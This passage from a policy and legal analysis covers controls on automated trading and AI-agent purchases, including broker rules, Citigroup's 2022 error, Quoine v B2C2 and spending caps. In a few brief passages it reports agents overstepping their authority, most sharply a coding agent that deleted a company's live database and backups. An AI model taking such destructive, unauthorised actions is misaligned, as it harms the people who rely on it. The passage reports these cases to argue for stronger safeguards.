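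There are good practical reasons to make the broker responsible. Anyone can write a trading program, perhaps anonymously or from abroad, but every order has to pass through a registered broker, which the SEC can inspect and fine. The broker also knows how much the client can afford to lose, and generally has to complete the client's trades if the client can't pay. It can also block an oversized order without understanding the program that sent it.

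The author may also be hard to identify. At Knight, Power Peg's original programmers seem to have written code that worked. It became dangerous later, when staff moved the counter, reused the flag and missed a server. A regulator applying a rule aimed at the author would have to divide the blame among them, whereas the market access rule only requires it to determine whether the broker had adequate controls.

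FINRA requires people at its member firms who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register individually. This requirement doesn't cover an outside developer who sells software to a broker's client.

The disadvantage is that brokers become wary of clients. If a small trading firm pays $2,000 a month in commission and a fault in its program could cost the broker $5 million, that loss would equal more than 200 years of commission. The sensible response is to set low limits, charge more or refuse the client. A careful firm with an unusual strategy may struggle to get access as much as a careless one, because the broker can't easily tell them apart. A large firm can avoid this by becoming a broker itself, but a small one usually can't afford to.

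JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes 2014 guidance from SEC staff on when brokers may delegate checks to clients. A broker may assign specific regulatory checks to a client by contract, but only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. Even then, the broker with market access keeps overall responsibility, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

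These burdens seem worth accepting because a program's mistakes can move prices for everyone else within minutes. But the rule mostly controls the size and form of orders. If a client's program buys shares in the wrong company at a normal price, and the client can afford them, the order will pass every financial check.

### Customers who connect an AI agent

That gap matters more now that ordinary customers can let LLM agents trade for them. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect agents from outside companies to a dedicated account (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, and they had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* lists IG Group and eToro among the other brokers with similar connections.

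Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that a connected agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the one dedicated to it. Customers approve each trade by default but can let the agent trade without asking. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls 2% or more in a day. Suppose a customer deposits $3,000 and gives this instruction, and the stock falls 3% one morning. The agent should buy once, but it checks the price every ten minutes, treats each check as a new fall, and buys 30 times that day. If the stock then falls another 20%, she loses about $600 instead of $20.

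The market access rule probably wouldn't have stopped these orders. Each was small, she had the money, and orders ten minutes apart may not look like duplicates. The rule also applies to the firm that sends the order to the exchange, which may not be the broker whose app she uses. Knight's 212 orders, for example, came from other brokers' customers. Her best protection is the dedicated account, which works like a preset capital limit because the agent can't spend more than the $3,000 she put in. It would protect her less if the agent could borrow or use options strategies that can lose more than the original investment.

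She bears the $600 loss. Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for their agents' trades and must make sure that the agent works as intended. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (2026) reports that every provider leaves these losses with the customer. The refund rules for bank payments don't help her either, because Regulation E excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker.

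Robinhood's disclaimer is compatible with the market access rule, which requires a broker to control orders but doesn't require it to supervise whoever or whatever generates them. It is also reasonable for a broker not to pay for every bad investment an agent makes. The broker may never see the customer's instruction, and if it had to pay, it would probably stop accepting agents. The agent's developer is better able to prevent the agent from misreading the instruction, as is also the case with payments.

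But Robinhood also warns that an agent's strategy may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and makes the customer responsible for monitoring it. This is harder to justify, because the customer may be asleep, while the broker can refuse orders from the account at any moment. A broker that controls access should at least have to offer limits on how often and how much an agent can trade, and pay when those limits fail. European rules go further for trading firms that use algorithms, and require them to have a way to cancel all their orders at once.

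American regulators have said little about this arrangement. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Ruppert warned on FINRA's behalf that agents may exceed their user's intended authority and that their actions can be hard to trace. The article creates no new requirements and says that existing rules still apply when member firms use AI. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider human oversight and limits on what agents can do. This guidance is mainly about agents that brokers use themselves, and it doesn't say what a broker owes a customer who uses her own agent.

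In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats put that question to the SEC. They asked it to say by 31 July whether using an outside agent changes any of a broker's duties, what liability the developer bears, and whether the SEC had required safeguards such as position limits. The blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, found no public reply by 13 August. In October the SEC (2026) included "super intelligence" in its inspection priorities for the coming year. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, explains that a September executive order told federal agencies to use this name for AI. The SEC's announcement does not mention customers' agents, and Hunter describes more attention to threats such as deepfaked voices than in the previous year.

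The letter also raises the possibility that agents trained on similar data will react to news in the same way. If 50,000 agents each sold $2,000 of the same share after the same false report, they would sell $100 million, perhaps within minutes. Every order could be within its customer's limit, and because the customers own the shares, the sales would not put their brokers' capital at risk. The market access rule would have stopped Knight because one firm was sending all the orders. If the orders came from 50,000 customers spread across several brokers, no single firm might notice anything unusual.

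## Citigroup's 2022 error and European rules for trading algorithms

European rules for trading algorithms cover the orders a firm's software sends and how the firm tests, monitors and stops that software. Citigroup's London brokerage was subject to these rules on 2 May 2022, when one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a sale of $444 billion. Unlike Knight, which lacked many of the controls it needed, Citigroup had dozens of limits and warnings and two monitoring teams, so its case is more useful for understanding how existing controls fail.

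### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader wanted to offset the risk of a client's trade by selling a $58 million basket of shares that matched a European index. The order screen had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

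Another field multiplied the units by the previous day's closing price, which should have revealed the mistake. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the number they expected, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings. Some came from hard blocks, which stop an order outright, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can override. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, also investigated. Its *Final Notice* (2024) reports 65 hard-block warnings, which leaves 646 soft ones. The box mixed the two kinds and showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through 40 screens. The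 trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling, which the box allowed.

The most important warning, at the bottom of the list, came from Citigroup's soft block on baskets worth over $100 million. Because the price feed was down, the message indicated only that the software could not find the basket's value. One missing price had therefore disabled both the field the trader checked and the warning that should have caught the mistake, and a faulty sensor exposes an insulin pump to the same kind of failure.

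A final box showed the value of the orders that remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

### What the controls stopped

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the system that runs the trading algorithms | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
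| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion. When the FCA announced its fine, it said the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion, but that figure includes $7 billion that failed only because data was missing or a market was closed for a public holiday.

London's hard limits let 291 orders through because they applied to each order separately. The limit was $2 billion an order, and these orders averaged about $670 million. London had no hard limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and by the time of the error it was $4 billion. That limit was nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, but it would have cancelled the entire basket. A limit can therefore be high enough never to interfere with ordinary work and still stop an error like this one.

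Another hard block would have worked. It stopped any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

The algorithm worked as designed. It split each order into small pieces and spread them over the day, following the usual pattern of trading. This slow pace probably limited the damage more than the monitoring did. In just under 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than 1% of what it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

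The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed the work over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million and escalated none of them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for a cause. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

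The trader noticed that the desk's position was badly wrong, found the mistake at 9:07, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts.

Another control should have suspended trading in any stock whose price moved too far. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. The bank did not review the threshold for the next two years. Temporary changes like this are easy to forget because nobody complains about a loose limit. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

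### The £61.6 million in fines

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million. Without a 30% discount for settling early, the total would have been £88.1 million. Unlike Knight's penalty, the fines exceeded the firm's trading loss.

The FCA based its fine on the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. This method is sensible because the fine grows with each year that a firm fails to copy a safeguard it already uses elsewhere.

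The PRA and Citigroup's own auditors had complained repeatedly about the firm's trading controls since 2018. In one episode the PRA describes, traders changed a maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the approval Citigroup's policy required. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. A test that followed an oversized basket from the order screen to the exchange might have revealed the missing limit.

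### Article 17 and RTS 6

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective controls, including limits and safeguards against mistaken orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the details. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

Under EU rules, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically decides some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. The definition excludes software that only chooses which exchange receives an order, and software that suggests an investment to a trader who then places the order without an algorithm. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, adds that if a computer chose the price or quantity, the rules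 apply even when a trader approves each order. This is stricter than the US approach to clinical software, where human review can lead to an exemption.

Before releasing or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and that it still works under stress. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release, and the firm must set limits in advance on what the algorithm can trade and how much. The firm must also record who made each material change, who approved it and when. At Knight, such a record might have shown staff sooner which change to investigate.

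RTS 6 then requires several pre-trade controls:

- price limits
- a maximum value and a maximum size for each order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a throttle that disables an algorithm after it has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on

A throttle would suit the earlier example, in which an agent bought $100 of a falling stock 30 times in a day. If the throttle had stopped the agent after five purchases, the customer would have lost about $100 instead of $600 when the stock later fell 20%.

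European rules require both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor an algorithm while it is trading, and alerts to appear within five seconds. The covering desk's alerts at Citigroup arrived within seconds, but the bank's failure shows that a deadline for producing alerts doesn't ensure that anyone understands them.

Finally, the firm must assess its own systems and controls every year. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. As part of the assessment, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

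### What the kill switch can and cannot do

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest.

A kill switch cancels unexecuted orders but cannot undo completed trades. If an algorithm has sold 300 shares of a 1,000-share order, cancelling withdraws the other 700, but the firm can buy back the 300 only at the current price, and a large repurchase may disturb the market again. Citigroup's trader stopped the remaining orders but could not reverse the $1.4 billion of completed sales. The algorithm was selling about $100 million a minute on average, so cancelling after five minutes would have left roughly $500 million sold,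 and by then the market had already fallen.

Cancelling orders also doesn't necessarily stop the program that sends them. If Knight had cancelled its open orders while Power Peg was running, the program would have sent more. RTS 6 separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and managing its remaining positions without disrupting the market.

And somebody has to know that there is something to cancel. For the first ten minutes at Citigroup, nobody did.

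### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that yearly self-assessments had improved since 2018. But some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6 in those assessments, including the rules on outsourcing. Others had out-of-date policies, basic simulation tests, or no clear record of who was responsible for a control. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who built them.

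Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the product. This problem would probably be worse for a firm that uses an LLM agent built on another company's model.

The review is encouraging, but it covered only ten firms and relied heavily on documents the firms had written about themselves. Citigroup's written controls might have looked reasonable too. The FCA's follow-up was fairly light. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, says that the FCA required two of the firms to give formal assurances of improvement (attestations). By September 2025 the FCA had sent no further data requests.

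ESMA's briefing followed a review that national regulators carried out after the 2022 crash. Much of the briefing reads like a response to Citigroup's mistakes. It isn't binding, but national regulators are likely to use it when they inspect firms.

Under the briefing's reading of RTS 6, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are strongly recommended. A trader or trading desk must not be able to override a hard block, even with a third party's agreement, or get around it by splitting a large order into several small ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader have to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as entering the order again. This is better than a button that dismisses 646 warnings together, though a trader who has misread the screen might repeat the mistake. Making the trader type the basket's total value might work better, since few people would type "196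 billion" without noticing the error.

ESMA also expects firms to apply limits both to the original order and to the smaller orders an algorithm makes from it. The firm should keep a running total of the smaller orders to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, a check Knight lost when it moved its counter.

### Outsourced and AI-based algorithms

A firm that buys or outsources a trading algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6. The firm can require the vendor by contract to meet technical standards that the firm can't meet itself, but it can't transfer the responsibility. ESMA says the firm should help set the algorithm's limits and be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent. A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must apply its own limits to their orders, as the US rule also requires.

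Reed and colleagues would object that this makes a firm answerable for software it can neither understand nor control. The objection is fairly weak for limits and suspension, which do not require the firm to understand the algorithm, but much stronger for testing and explanation, where the firm depends on what the vendor tells it.

ESMA also considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading if it executes orders from another market participant's algorithm. Its example involves two firms, so it is unclear whether the same would apply to a broker whose retail customer connects an LLM agent to her account. If it did, the broker would need a throttle and real-time monitoring for the agent's orders, which would give European customers more protection than Robinhood's customers have.

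MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI, so ESMA applies their existing requirements to it. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of how an algorithm works, so the firm must be able to explain how AI affects its decisions. The yearly self-assessment should cover the use of AI, and firms should consider retesting an algorithm after retraining any part of it. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. When setting limits, firms should account for trading signals from generative AI and other systems that may respond differently to the same input.

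This last point makes testing much harder. An LLM agent that buys a share after reading a news story in one test may do nothing after reading the same story in the next. A firm would need to run each test many times and repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model, but it may not know about an update unless its contract requires notice. The demand for explanations is also hard to meet, as it is with clinical software built on a language model.

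The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't classify AI-based trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

### The Senior Managers Regime

Citigroup's shareholders, not the people who ran the desk, ultimately pay for a fine on the bank. The UK's Senior Managers Regime is meant to give those people a personal reason to prevent failures. It began in March 2016 for banks and the largest investment firms, and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities.

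To punish a senior manager for a firm's breach, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that job could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The regulator can also ban someone from the industry. Firms must certify every year that staff below the senior managers who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

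At Citigroup, the regulator would start with the person whose written statement of responsibilities covered the London desk's controls. It could argue that a reasonable manager would have copied New York's basket limit, especially after the PRA's warnings. The manager might reply that several people had held the job since 2013, that the technology and risk departments shared responsibility for the controls, and that Citigroup was already fixing the problems its auditors had found. The statement doesn't establish whether the manager acted reasonably, and it isn't obvious who would win.

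The regime appears never to have led to a public sanction over a trading algorithm. Both Citigroup notices penalise only the firm. The PRA's enforcement action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA on the case.

The closest precedent is from retail banking. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready. A senior manager who relies on a developer's assurances when letting its LLM agent trade could face a similar charge.

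The threat of a sanction may influence firms even if none has been imposed over an algorithm. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that some firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm. This requirement could make managers more careful, or give them so many changes to approve that they stop reading them, like the trader faced with 711 warnings.

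## Quoine v B2C2: whether a mistaken trade between programs stands

Citigroup could not reverse its completed sales, and the exchanges cancelled only a few of Knight's trades. Contract law determines whether the other party can keep the benefit of a trade that a program made by mistake. The leading case, Quoine v B2C2, arose on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore.

### How ether sold at 250 times its price

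Quoine ran an exchange on which people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, which means keeping offers to buy and sell open so that other people can trade. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 and forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert for this kind of failure was off, so nobody noticed.

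Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders. This was dangerous for two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange continually calculated the cost of buying back the ether they owed at current prices. If plenty of ether is on offer at 0.04 bitcoin each, a trader who owes 100 ether can buy it back for 4 bitcoin. If only 10 ether are on offer at that price and the rest cost 10 bitcoin each, the total is 900.4 bitcoin, and the trader looks bankrupt. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that the two customers might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

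By then, the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange did not check whether a customer could pay for a forced purchase.

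At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Four weeks before the trades, Quoine had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that simply posting the statement did not change the contract, and that its wording would not have covered these trades anyway. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades had never been binding, because the two customers had bought by mistake.

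### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges ruled against Quoine. Their reasoning on mistake ran roughly as follows:

1. Two programs can make a binding contract even if nobody on either side knows about it at the time. An English court had already treated insurers as bound by policies that their software issued automatically.
2. One side's mistake undoes a contract only if the other side knew about it. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other side merely should have known, but only if it behaved unconscionably.
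3. Both programs were deterministic, which means that the same input always produced the same output. They could do only what their programmers had set them up to do, so the knowledge that matters is the programmer's.
4. The relevant period runs from the time of programming until the contract. A programmer who later discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.
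5. The court must therefore ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.
6. Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, had not considered forced purchases, and did not know about Quoine's fault until afterwards. The contracts therefore stood.

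Under *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old, a mistake normally has to concern a term of the contract. The majority also thought the mistake argument failed on this simpler ground, because Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken only about how the exchange would operate. This seems technical, since they didn't expect the price, and the price is a term. But it means the test of the programmer's knowledge was partly a second reason for a result the court had already reached.

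The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to restore the bitcoin because its price had risen so much, which left B2C2 with a claim for damages.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening that night would have concluded. In his view, any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2's own email was good evidence of this.

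Mance's best argument is that the majority's test leaves out the facts that normally reveal a mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market will realise this from the price. But a programmer can't know in advance what the market will look like on the night of the trade. Under the majority's test, the trade stands unless he knew that every possible trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. A programmer with any sensible reason for choosing that price would almost never know this, however absurd the trade turned out to be. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not accept that people who use them agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

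The majority replied that the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results, and that giving them one afterwards would make every automated trade less certain. This objection is serious because programs can resell what they buy within seconds. B2C2's program had used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have let a court refuse to undo a trade if undoing it would harm an innocent third party, but nobody had argued that point.

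It also matters that Quoine caused the problem, because making it pay gives exchanges a reason to update their passwords properly and to check whether customers can afford forced purchases. Mance answered that a mouse could have eaten through a cable with the same result, and that even a careless exchange did not deserve to lose perhaps millions of dollars. His view seems better for a price this extreme, at least when someone spots the error within hours. But courts elsewhere may not be able to follow it. The majority read the English cases as suggesting, on balance, that English courts have no similar power to set aside a contract for one side's mistake.

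### When nobody programmed the response

The judgment covers only deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose a wholesaler's LLM agent misreads a price list and offers £600 espresso machines for £6 each. A café owner has told her own agent to buy ten machines for at most £7,000, and it orders them for £60. To cancel the sale, the wholesaler has to show that the café's side knew, or should have known, about the mistake. But nobody decided in advance how the café's agent would respond to such a low price, and the developer trained the model without knowing that the price list existed.

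The café owner's own knowledge is the closest substitute. The Singapore Court of Appeal also took into account what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract, and her instruction to the agent is some evidence of what she had in mind, as Boonen's code was for him. If she had told the agent to look for pricing errors, the wholesaler would have a good case. But she gave an ordinary instruction and went to bed, so she would probably keep the machines. This rule rewards people for not looking. Courts treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but someone who leaves a purchase to an agent isn't doing that.

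The court could instead consider what the deployer knew. If the shopping service had instructed all its agents to buy anything selling for less than a tenth of its usual price, the service would resemble a programmer who set out to exploit mistakes, and it would be fair to hold that against a customer who benefits. In most cases, though, the deployer knows nothing about the particular order, only that agents sometimes come across mispriced goods. If that general knowledge were enough, almost any cheap purchase would be open to challenge.

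Mance's reasonable observer test is the best of the three because it doesn't require anyone to have known anything. Ten espresso machines for £60 is plainly a mistake, but the test is harder to apply to less extreme prices. At £450, the wholesaler might be having a sale, and the café owner should be able to rely on the order.

An LLM agent might also write something like "this price is probably a typo" and then place the order anyway. It would be strange if the café owner could then keep the machines on the ground that nobody had noticed the mistake. But an agent's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, so a court shouldn't treat the text as proof of what the agent "knew". The text is better evidence that a reasonable person would have seen the mistake.

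Part of the majority's reasoning may help the wholesaler. The court held the traders to the results partly because they had accepted whatever their programs did within "their programmed parameters". An LLM agent has few such parameters unless someone sets them, for example a minimum price, so the wholesaler can argue that it never agreed to be bound by whatever its agent might offer. The café owner would reply that the wholesaler chose to sell through an agent without a minimum price and should bear that risk.

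### Cancelling trades by price and deadline

Stock exchanges avoid questions about knowledge by using numbers. Under the rule of Nasdaq (2022) on "clearly erroneous" trades, a trade outside normal hours qualifies for cancellation if its price differs from a reference price, usually the last sale, by at least:

- 20% for shares priced up to $25
- 10% for shares above $25 and up to $50
- 6% for shares above $50

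If a share last sold for $40 and someone pays $45 for it before the market opens, the difference is 12.5% and Nasdaq can cancel the trade. At $43 the difference is 7.5%, so the trade stands. If an event affects 20 or more stocks, the threshold is 30%, which helps explain why exchanges cancelled so few of Knight's trades. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets the same thresholds for off-exchange trades in listed shares.

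A firm generally has to complain within 30 minutes. Nasdaq usually decides within another 30, and must do so before the market opens the next day. These deadlines limit the problem of resales, because a buyer soon knows whether it can keep the shares.

During normal trading hours, most trades no longer qualify for cancellation. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022) explains that exchanges now reject orders that would trade outside a band around the recent price. Nasdaq argued that preventing a bad trade could offer better protection than cancelling it afterwards. Trades inside the band are final, with a few exceptions such as system failures.

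The trades on Quoine's exchange would have exceeded any of these thresholds. But they took place around midnight and nobody complained for about six hours, so the customers would have missed the deadline and had to rely on the exchange's officials, who can cancel trades on their own initiative until the next opening. The reference price would also have mattered. The forced orders bought ether at rising prices before they reached B2C2's offers, so the last sale might already have been far above the market rate, although Nasdaq can choose a different reference price during widespread system problems.

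These rules are quick and predictable, but they cover only bad prices, so an agent's purchase of the wrong shares at the market price would stand. The rules also need a reliable reference price and an exchange that both sides have agreed to obey. A wholesaler selling espresso machines has neither. A large online marketplace could create something similar, for example by cancelling any order at less than a fifth of the item's usual price if the seller complains within an hour.

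### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can enact. The UN Information Service (2024) announced in July 2024 that UNCITRAL had adopted one on automated contracting, which covers contracts made with AI. Under article 7, an automated system's action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. An unexpected result alone doesn't change whose act it is.

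Article 8 creates an exception. The other party can't rely on what the system did if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A country can adopt the model law without this article.

According to UNCITRAL's guide, article 8 is mainly for non-deterministic AI, but it also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. It could therefore help a user if an attacker hijacked their agent and the other party should have noticed. The drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind, based on how someone designed and deployed a system, which would have been close to the Singapore majority's approach. They left it out because contract law varies so much between countries, and judges will have to work out which facts matter.

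Article 8 would probably let the wholesaler cancel the order at £6 but not at £450. Whether it would have changed the result in Singapore is less clear. The guide's test is what a reasonable person "in the same situation" as the other party would have known. B2C2 loses if that means someone watching the market at midnight, but may still win if it means someone asleep while a program trades. The parties' agreement also overrides the article, so B2C2 could have relied on the term that made filled orders irreversible.

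The first condition may also become harder to meet as more people learn that agents misread prices, because a court may then decide that the wholesaler could reasonably have expected its own agent to do so. It would be better for the court to ask whether the wholesaler could have expected this particular offer, since otherwise the exception would disappear just as agents became common.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate the model law into its own approach or rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could use, though the European Law Institute had not yet approved the May draft. Voluntary terms may be the quickest solution for companies that trade with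 each other regularly, but an agent that buys from a new seller every day will usually have to accept the seller's terms.

None of these rules helps the customer whose agent booked flights for the wrong weekend, because the price was normal and the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake. The model law leaves any claim against the agent's provider to other rules.

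## Spending limits and stop controls for LLM agents

Under the law, users often bear the loss from an agent's mistake, so a control that keeps the loss small may help them more than a legal claim. Infusion pumps and brokers' trading systems have long had limits and stop controls. These can work even if nobody understands why the software went wrong, which makes them attractive for LLM agents, whose mistakes are hard to predict.

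### What the older controls depended on

Four conditions made these controls work in medicine and trading:

1. Every action passed through one gate. An order could reach the exchange only through a broker, and insulin could reach the patient only through the pump.
2. The gate could measure the quantity that mattered, such as dollars or units of insulin.
3. Someone had set the threshold in advance, so nobody had to choose one in the middle of a failure.
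4. The system had a safe state. A pump can fall back to a preset basal rate, and a trading firm can usually stop sending orders without doing much harm.

Knight had a $2 million threshold but no gate that enforced it, so meeting some of the conditions is not enough. How well an LLM agent meets them depends on what it is doing:

| Action | One gate | Measurable quantity | Threshold in advance | Safe state |
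|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Yes, if the agent has only one way to pay | Money | Easy to set | Usually no payment |
| Sending messages | Yes, if it uses one account | The number of messages, but not what they promise | Easy for numbers, hard for content | Usually silence |
| Editing records | Usually the database's login system | The number of changes, but not their importance | Possible for each type of change | The previous version, if a copy exists |
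| Calling other agents | Rarely | The number of calls, but not what the other agents then do | Hard to set | Depends on what they have already started |

Limits suit payments best, though an agent that can also use a card saved in the user's browser can bypass them. They suit messages much less well. Air Canada had to pay because of what its chatbot told one passenger, and a limit of 100 messages a day would not have prevented that.

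*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by a business owner posting as lifeof_jer, describes a coding agent that deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the company's hosting provider. A limit on the number of changes would have counted this as one change. It would be better to restrict the type of action, so that the agent can edit records but not delete them, and to keep backups where the agent's login doesn't work.

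When an agent calls other agents, the user's controls may not apply to them. If it asks a travel company's agent to arrange a trip, that agent may have its own payment card and may call further agents. The user can cap what she pays the travel company, but she has no control over what its agent does with her passport details.

### $200 a purchase and $500 a day

Suppose a small office gives an agent a company card to buy supplies. The card issuer refuses any purchase that is over $200 or would take the day's total over $500. The table shows what these caps would do about five faults, assuming the office can't return anything.

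| Fault | Loss without caps | Loss with caps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a price and orders a $2,000 chair | $2,000 | $0 |
| It orders the same $100 of paper every ten minutes for 24 hours | $14,400 | $500 |
| It buys $180 of toner that doesn't fit the printer | $180 | $180 |
| It signs up for software at $90 a month with a 24-month minimum | $2,160 | $2,160 |
| It overpays by $6 on each of 20 small orders a day for 250 working days | $30,000 | $30,000 |

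The caps work well against large or fast mistakes, but the daily cap limits only how quickly the office loses money. If the agent ordered paper up to the daily cap for 30 days and nobody noticed, the office would lose $15,000, so it also needs a monthly cap.

The caps don't prevent a purchase that is cheap but unsuitable. For the software, the issuer sees a payment of $90, but the office has committed to paying $2,160.

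The most expensive fault in the table, the $6 overpayments, doesn't trigger a cap either. Anthropic's vending machine similarly lost money through low prices and discounts, and Gardhouse and colleagues add that Claude failed to recognise when people were exploiting its prices. A spending cap would not have counted those losses, because they came from the agent's sales. To find errors like these, someone has to compare a sample of prices with what other shops charge.

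A cap that works for one agent can also fail when the office runs several. If each of four agents has its own daily cap of $500, the office can lose $2,000 a day. A shared cap is safer, but only if one system keeps the count. Suppose the agents share a $500 cap and have spent $400 when two of them check the budget at the same moment. Each finds $100 left and spends it, which brings the total to $600. The card issuer can prevent this by reserving the money for the first purchase before it considers the second.

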